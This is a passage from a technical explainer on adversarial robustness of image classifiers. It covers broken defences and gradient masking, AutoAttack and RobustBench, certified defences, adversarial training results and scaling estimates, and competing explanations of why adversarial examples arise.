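| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 2020 | 35% | 15% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 2020 | 50% | 32% |

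Some of the original tests were too short. The original test of the ensemble diversity defense ran its main attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered accuracy to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times on each image brought it down to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already misclassifies and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

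In other cases the published results already showed a problem. The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and a classifier that always sees the same grey square is right on only 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. The attack must therefore have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable, and they removed those operations.

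The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. Changing the pixels by less than 0.1% can make the network's scores jump, so the gradient at any point is accurate only very close to that point. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image smoothed out the jumps and gave the attack a usable direction.

Several of the defences made adversarially trained networks less robust. With thermometer encoding, adversarial training reached 30% accuracy under attack, while Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training alone. With ME-Net, accuracy was 32%, compared with over 40% for the same kind of network without it. This is probably because adversarial training needs strong attacks. If the defence masks the gradient, the attacks used in training fail too, and the network is never trained on the images it should learn to resist.

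Detectors, which reject suspicious images, failed in a similar way. One relied on the idea that random noise changes a classifier's scores more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, and its makers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted each image until its class scores matched those of a real picture from another class. The detector then caught at most 17% of the altered images, and none when the researchers also accounted for the noise in making their adjustments.

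Small mistakes in the test code can have the same effect as a masked gradient. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated this on a defence from a top computer security conference. The network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92%. Under its makers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the part of the test set that Carlini used. A working attack can't raise accuracy, because it can always leave an image unchanged. Carlini changed one character in the code, which reversed the attack's direction along the gradient, and accuracy fell to 5%.

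### AutoAttack and its four attacks

Since so many researchers had tested their own defences badly, Croce and Hein built a test that leaves them nothing to adjust. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds:

1. A version of PGD on the standard loss that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves them unless at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, and then it returns to the best point so far. This catches networks that look robust only because someone chose a poor step size.
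2. The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this loss divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 0, the ratio is 2/5, and multiplying everything by 100 doesn't change it. The attack also aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which for one network lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%.
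3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It uses the gradients of the scores instead of the loss, and this helps against some masked networks.
4. Square Attack, which changes random squares of pixels and uses no gradient at all.

The next table shows why one attack is not enough. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, standard loss | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original report |
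|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Network with very large scores | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the network with ordinary adversarial training, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB fails on every image, while Square Attack does best. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so bad gradients don't affect it.

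Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and lists the same four types of attack.

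Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, and results on the k-winners-take-all defence support this. AutoAttack left one version of the defence with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' purpose-built attack left another version with 0.16%. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, which is consistent with this argument. Later attacks have also improved on AutoAttack, and one beat it on 16 of 20 defended networks, according to the literature review in Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026).

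### What RobustBench excludes

The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack and accepts only the kinds of network on which AutoAttack tends to be reliable. Croce and colleagues set three conditions. The network's gradient with respect to the pixels must generally be non-zero, which excludes defences that round the input, such as thermometer encoding. The network must always give the same output for the same image, which excludes ME-Net and other randomised defences. Finally, it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. This excludes Defense-GAN, for example, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce.

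These rules exclude most defences that merely hinder attacks, but they also exclude any randomised defence that works. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and plan to relax the rules if reliable tests for such defences appear. AutoAttack raises a warning when its result for an accepted network looks doubtful. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the ranking also shows the lower figure.

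### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Neither result used adversarial training, and the CIFAR-100 figure was 5 points above the best result at the time. With some adversarial training, the reported accuracies rose to 78% and 51%.

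Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network receives four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It makes a separate prediction from many of its layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often fails on earlier ones. A voting rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions. It rescales them so that no layer or class can dominate, and scores each class by, for example, its third-highest value across the layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on the network produced changes that people can interpret, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Earlier robust networks had shown the same property, so this looked like independent evidence that the new network was robust.

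In November 2024, a team including Carlini and Tramèr announced that an adaptive attack had cut the accuracy of a defence called multi-resolution self-ensembles to nearly zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each limited to a change of 8/255. Because of a bug, it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total could reach 160/255. Fort found the error within weeks, and the team acknowledged it. In January 2025, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under attacks within the proper limit. The paper added that some of the successful attacks also changed what people saw in the picture.

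The team then corrected the attack and worked with a second group that had been testing the defence independently. Their joint paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), gives the following results for networks they trained with the public code.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
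| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging the gradient over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy without the voting rule, CrossMax, so CrossMax had mostly been masking the gradient. Two existing checks would have revealed the problem. In the first, a plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, but became much smoother when the random changes were held constant. In the second, Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial version nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

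Zhang and colleagues tested 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, and they could not test the largest networks because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Fort's figure of over 20% may therefore be right for his version, though it is still less than half of the original 48%. The interpretable changes were poor evidence of robustness, since the broken network also produced them.

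To avoid repeating their own bug, Zhang and colleagues now save the final altered images to disk and have a second program measure the changes and count the errors.

### Proof instead of attack

A proof shows that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer to a given image, including changes that no attack has tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

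Exact verification must cover every on-off pattern that a network's ReLUs can take when the image changes within the allowed limit. The network is linear within each pattern, which makes a single pattern easy to check. If the limit is small, most ReLUs may never switch, but each one that can switch doubles the number of patterns, so 10 of them give 1,024 and 100 give about 10³⁰. Good software rules out many patterns at once, but the number left to check can still grow exponentially. The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 has 65,536 ReLUs after its first layer alone.

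Bound propagation is much faster. It computes the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, layer by layer, and checks whether the correct class must stay in the lead. However, it ignores how the units depend on one another. Suppose two units both copy the same pixel value x, and the lead of the correct class is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The lead is always 0.1, whatever the value of x. If x is 0.5 and the budget is 0.04, each unit lies between 0.46 and 0.54, so the method calculates a lowest possible lead of 0.46 − 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.02. This is above zero, which proves the answer safe. With a budget of 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the proof fails even though the true lead is still 0.1. The bounds get looser with each layer, so bound propagation certifies little on deep networks unless their training kept the bounds tight.

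For small networks trained this way, the accuracy that can be proven may be close to the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network with 98.38% clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between the last two figures, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. The earlier attack-based figure for the same network, 96.38%, was well above that range. This network was also the most robust of the nine MNIST networks in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, however, they judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training at large budgets.

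Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies all of them and takes a majority vote. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves one class winning with probability p, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from the section on shifted images. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, exactly the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

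The guarantee is probabilistic because p is estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99.7%, which makes the radius 0.69 at σ = 0.25. That radius is too small to cover the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. To cover them all with 1,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 0.63, more than half the distance from black to white, and few small pictures stay recognisable under that much noise. For a 224×224 colour photograph, the required radius rises to about 12. The vote also multiplies the computation for every classification by the number of copies.

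These limits remain. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that the radii smoothing can certify are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that smoothing requires substantial extra computation. Proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### Checking a reported robustness figure

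- Look for the norm and the budget, and compare only figures that share both. A network that resists one kind of change may not resist others. Talluri cites a comparison of 16 networks under nine kinds of attack in which the worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.
- Find out whether the figure comes from attacks or from a proof. With attacks the true value may be lower, and with a proof it may be higher.
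- If the defence uses rounding, randomness or a loop, give little weight to AutoAttack alone. Look for an adaptive attack by someone other than the defence's makers, which usually requires public code and a public network.
- Check whether more steps and more restarts still lower the accuracy. For one defence, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used ten restarts, and lost only one further point, which suggests that their attack had converged.
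- Watch for the five signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list: one-step attacks beat repeated ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random search succeeds where gradients fail, a larger budget doesn't lower accuracy, or an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to zero. Their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that these signs miss some cases.
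- Check how many images and which attacks the test used. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies came out about 0.5 points above the official ranking. With 2,500 images and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is already 1.8 points, so a lead of one point over a network tested elsewhere means very little.

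## How far does training on attacked images reduce the errors?

Training on attacked images, or adversarial training, is the main defence that has held up under independent testing. CIFAR-10 networks trained this way average 53% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and the best reaches 75%, whereas standard networks score close to 0%. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by several points. It also protects much less against kinds of attack that were absent from training, and it doesn't reliably help with shifted images. Perfect accuracy under attack is probably impossible, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

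### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Suppose one network has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 6 on their worst versions, and another has 0.4 and 1.3. The first network is better by the objective of standard training, and the second is better by that of adversarial training. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, the network's confidence in the correct class stays above 50% under every allowed change, so none of these changes can cause an error.

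Mądry and colleagues used PGD to approximate the inner maximum. One step of their training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with PGD from a random starting point, using the network's current parameters. On CIFAR-10, this took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Take an ordinary training step, using the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, and then discard those images.

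Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut because it shows that a gradient descent step computed at the worst δ also lowers the maximum loss. Its conditions don't quite hold here, because ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

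### The first results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on attacked images with a budget of 0.3, or about 77 of the 255 brightness steps. It scored 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps. A longer attack, with 100 steps and 20 random starts per digit, lowered the score under attack to 89.3%. The same design with standard training scored 6.4% under the much weaker one-step attack.

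The network had learned features particularly suited to MNIST. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight, so the layer produced three copies of the digit with different brightness cut-offs. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 or lower a white one to no less than 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the change completely. Such cut-offs also fit the sharp drop in accuracy just beyond the training budget. But they are not the whole explanation, because when Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test digit.

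Colour photographs contain every brightness in between, and the results on CIFAR-10 were much worse. The table shows the accuracy of the two network designs from the attack experiments. After standard training, they scored 0.8% and 3.5% under 20-step PGD.

| Network | Attack used in training | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | One step | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
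| ResNet | PGD, 7 steps | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet | One step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training on one-step attacks gave no protection against PGD. Both networks were more accurate on one-step attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack changes images in so few ways that a network can learn to recognise the changes. Training on PGD worked far better. AutoAttack later lowered the wide network's accuracy to 44.0%, only slightly below its accuracy under PGD.

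The PGD-trained wide network made fewer errors when attackers had no access to it. It correctly classified 64.2% of images made by a PGD attack on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% of those made by an attack on a copy with standard training.

### Network size and overfitting

Making the ResNet's layers ten times as wide raised clean accuracy after PGD training by 7.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.1 points. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had only 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled its size. After PGD training, the smallest versions gave every digit the same label, although standard training made them accurate classifiers.

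Their explanation is that a robust classifier usually needs a more complicated boundary. A standard classifier only has to separate the training images, which are points in a space with one dimension per pixel value, but a robust one has to separate boxes around those points, each extending ε in every direction. A simple boundary that passes between all the points may still cut through many of the boxes.

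One-step adversarial training takes little compute, and with a random start it can work for a while. But it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly collapses. In an experiment in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), this happened in the ninth pass through the training data, at a budget of 16/255. Lin attributes the collapse to shortcuts that defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the parameters during training.

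Training on PGD also causes a slower version of the problem, called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows it in a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumped after 100 passes through the data, when the learning rate was first reduced, and then declined as training continued. More training images are an obvious remedy, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect that robust learning needs them.

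### Current robust accuracy and its price

Bunzel compared the 186 defended networks in the RobustBench ranking with undefended ones. The table gives the results for all four tracks. The accuracy drop is the average difference in clean accuracy between the defended networks and standard networks of the same or a similar design.

| Test set and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Accuracy cost, in points | Most robust network: clean / robust |
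|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 78.80% / 62.12% |

The most robust network in the first row misclassifies 640 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images before any attack and another 1,832 under AutoAttack.

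The drops in accuracy are approximate, because many of the defended designs have no published score after standard training. For those, Bunzel used the score of the closest design that has one. With exact matches only, the drop on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 7.92 points instead of 7.59, but on CIFAR-100 it is 13.96 instead of 17.47.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an undefended network classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly and no attacked ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network makes fewer errors overall than it only if more than about 7% of images are attacked. For the average defended network and its matched undefended counterpart, the break-even point is about 12%. Both break-even points would be lower if errors caused by an attacker did more harm than ordinary ones.

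The most robust network on each track uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function, such as a ReLU, the method takes values close to their average over the training set and replaces them with that average. If the average is 2 and the method blocks deviations of up to 0.2, then 1.9 and 2.1 both become 2, which removes a small change made by an attacker. Because the output is constant within that range, the method could also hide gradients from an attack, so part of the gain may not be real robustness.

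The record accuracy of 75.28% on attacked CIFAR-10 images apparently still stands, although the newest network in the ranking dates from 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares recent add-on defences for WRN-34-10, and two versions of a rival method from 2026 reach only about 48% and 50% accuracy under the strongest attack. Tests by Zhang and colleagues did not support the higher figure reported for "Ensemble everything everywhere".

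### What more computation can buy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem on CIFAR-10. This is hard to test because adversarial training takes so much computation. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as classifying the batch three times. A step with a ten-step attack and a loss that compares the outputs for clean and attacked images takes as much as classifying the batch 27 times, or nine times as much as an ordinary step.

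Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero if the two match. The settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. They then fitted a formula for the test loss L:

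L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is a minimum loss that doesn't depend on the size of either, but better images can lower it. The formula also predicted the loss well for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

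A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 · L

For a network with 267 million parameters and 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They add up to 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as many images would take 100 times as much computation and raise accuracy to only about 76%. With unlimited parameters and images, accuracy would level off at about 84% if the images came from the same generator and at 90% if they were perfect.

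Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at roughly this limit. They estimate that getting close to it, even with perfect images, would take about 10³⁰ operations, which is about 700 million times the computation used in their largest training run. Running that many operations on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would take about 3,000 years.

Both estimates extrapolate very far from the data. Another formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the limit at 87%. The constants also describe one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could change them. If the formula holds, using more hardware with the same method would not solve the problem.

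The formulas were useful over a shorter range. They indicated that the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the WRN-70-16, reached 71.59% after training on more images with the same computation. The largest run trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples, some of them repeated, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. The current record holder has the same architecture with the *MeanSparse* modification, which adds about 1.6 points of robust accuracy.

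### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team labelled every attacked image and then every clean version, marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled all of the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit of 90%.

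The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently made the image recognisable as something else. Most of the rest were too unclear to identify. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

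With only three participants, all from one research group, the agreement with the formula may be partly luck. The participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attacks did not cause all of their errors. Because the attacks targeted the network rather than the participants, 90% is not a human robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attack designed to fool people might lower it further.

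Still, every robustness score at this budget rests on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label, and in this study the assumption failed on about 7% of the test images for this network. A score of 100% would therefore be undesirable as well as unlikely, because the network would have to keep labelling a picture as a horse after it had come to look like a dog. Among scores in the 50s or 60s, a higher score still roughly indicates a better classifier, but near 90% it may not.

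None of this explains why standard networks score near zero, because attacks produce images that fool people mainly when the target network is already robust, according to earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite.

Attacks during training can also produce invalid images. In one example, the ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label remained "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training too.

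### Attacks that were absent from training

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust networks under six attacks that the networks had not been trained on. One used a larger ℓ∞ budget and another used the ℓ2 norm. Of the other four, one shifted the colours, one warped the image, and two made changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity.

The table shows a selection of the CIFAR-10 networks. "Shifted" is an average over newly collected images and the 15 standard corruptions.

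| Network | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Robust accuracy, familiar attack | The same, on shifted images | Robust accuracy, six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 with generated images, 2023 | 93.25% | 76.04% | 70.76% | 44.49% | 35.80% |
| Hybrid of a robust and a standard classifier, 2023 | 95.23% | 79.09% | 69.50% | 43.32% | 46.71% |
| Network by Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 85.14% | 66.96% | 53.84% | 32.45% | 46.20% |
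| Network by Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 84.92% | 66.51% | 52.68% | 31.68% | 26.54% |
| Network trained for corruptions, 2021 | 96.56% | 83.54% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.00% |

The most robust network under the familiar attack loses about half of its robust accuracy under the unfamiliar ones. The 2020 network ranks only 70th under the familiar attack, but it loses much less and is more robust than the top-ranked network under the unfamiliar attacks. Progress on the standard benchmark therefore does not reliably indicate progress in general robustness.

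Li and colleagues fitted a line to the results for the four attacks that don't use a norm. Its slope is 0.37, so each extra point of robust accuracy under the familiar attack goes with about a third of a point under these four. Extending the line to a perfect score under the familiar attack gives only about 38% under the four. The networks' results scatter widely around the line (R² is 0.62), so some methods could do better than it predicts.

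Attacks that change a few pixels by any amount are even more damaging. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an attack that uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to change, but keeps a change only if it brings the network closer to an error. Changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels lowered the accuracy of five networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks to between 3.1% and 8.5%. A standard network's accuracy fell to 6.0% after changes to 5 pixels, so ℓ∞ training helps, but only by making the attacker change more pixels. Two networks trained on pixel attacks still classified 34.8% and 58.0% of the images correctly after changes to 20 pixels.

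### Adversarial training and shifted images

Adversarial training and training for corruptions solve largely separate problems. In tests by Li and colleagues, the adversarially trained WRN-70-16 from 2023 loses 17 points of ordinary accuracy on shifted images. The network trained for corruptions loses 13 points and starts from a higher clean accuracy, but it has almost no resistance to attack. Mu and Gilmer found that adversarial training can even make a network much worse at classifying corrupted digits.

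Robustness to attack also weakens when the images change. Across the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy under the same kind of attack is on average 18 points lower on shifted images. The drop is 30 points for fog and 32 for altered contrast. Networks with similar results on the standard test can also differ greatly on shifted images. Gaussian noise lowers robust accuracy by 9 points on average, but by 46 points for one network.

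## Why do these errors occur?

Each of the five main explanations accounts for only some of the errors. Networks use patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. Images have thousands of dimensions, so even a small error rate under random noise usually means there is an error very close to the original image. Learning to resist attacks can take far more training images than learning to classify clean ones. Standard training favours the simplest clue that works on the training images, even if it fails elsewhere. Networks may also store more features than they can keep separate, which lets an attacker disturb one feature through many others. The explanations lead to different predictions about whether larger networks should make fewer of these errors.

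### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many adversarial changes add real evidence for the wrong class, in a form people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

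Suppose y·f(x) averages 2 for one feature and 0.3 for another, and an attacker can lower the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.8. Both features help on clean images. Under attack, the first still averages 1.5, but the second falls to −0.5 and points to the wrong class. Standard training rewards only accuracy on clean images, so the classifier learns to use both.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built new CIFAR-10 training sets. One was meant to contain only robust features:

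1. Take an adversarially trained network and a training image x.
2. Start from a different training image, picked at random, and adjust its pixels until the network's last-layer features match those for x.
3. Add the result to the new training set with the label of x.

A new network trained on these images in the standard way, without any attacks, kept some of its accuracy under attack. When Ilyas and colleagues used a standard network in step 1 instead, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

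For the other construction, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. Nearly every image in the resulting sets looks mislabelled to a person. The researchers trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
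|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result in the last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set has the label "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the test dogs frogs and score close to zero. This network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned largely from the invisible changes. The result for random labels is weaker evidence, because an attack can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that it accounts for a small part of the accuracy.

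This explanation also accounts for attacks that transfer from one network to another. If separately trained networks pick up the same invisible patterns, an attack that alters those patterns will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images.

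### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that pushes one ResNet-18 towards a wrong label while keeping ten others on the correct one. With the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, it succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Only 0.8% of its attacks also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment in which each class is always given the same wrong label. A network trained on PGD images scored 23.7% on ordinary test images, but one trained on the non-transferring images scored 2.5% because it had learned to match the visible objects to the wrong labels.

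Nakkiran also built a task that has no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that had memorised 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

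In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They argue that removing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether images that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. They counted an image as a bug of the original network if it hardly changed those outputs. When attacks were limited to very small changes, a sizeable share of the successful ones on CIFAR-10 were bugs. When larger changes were allowed, most successful attacks also changed the copies' outputs. Adversarial training protected against both kinds,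 although a change of 32/255 was enough to manipulate the shared patterns even after such training.

In the same paper, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the "robust" training set and found that standard training on it gave only 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. By their measure, the set still seems to contain fragile patterns. Choosing the right images therefore gives far less protection than the 2019 result suggested.

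Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the fragile patterns are informative in general. They built training sets containing only robust or only fragile features of Tiny ImageNet, and compared ordinary training with contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly. Training on the fragile set gave 65% of the accuracy of training on the full images with ordinary training, but only 7% with contrastive learning. For the robust set, the figures were 88% and 78% respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

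If that is right, making a network larger should not remove the problem, because the images still contain the patterns and standard training still rewards using them. A different training task might reduce the problem.

### Noise and the distance to the nearest error

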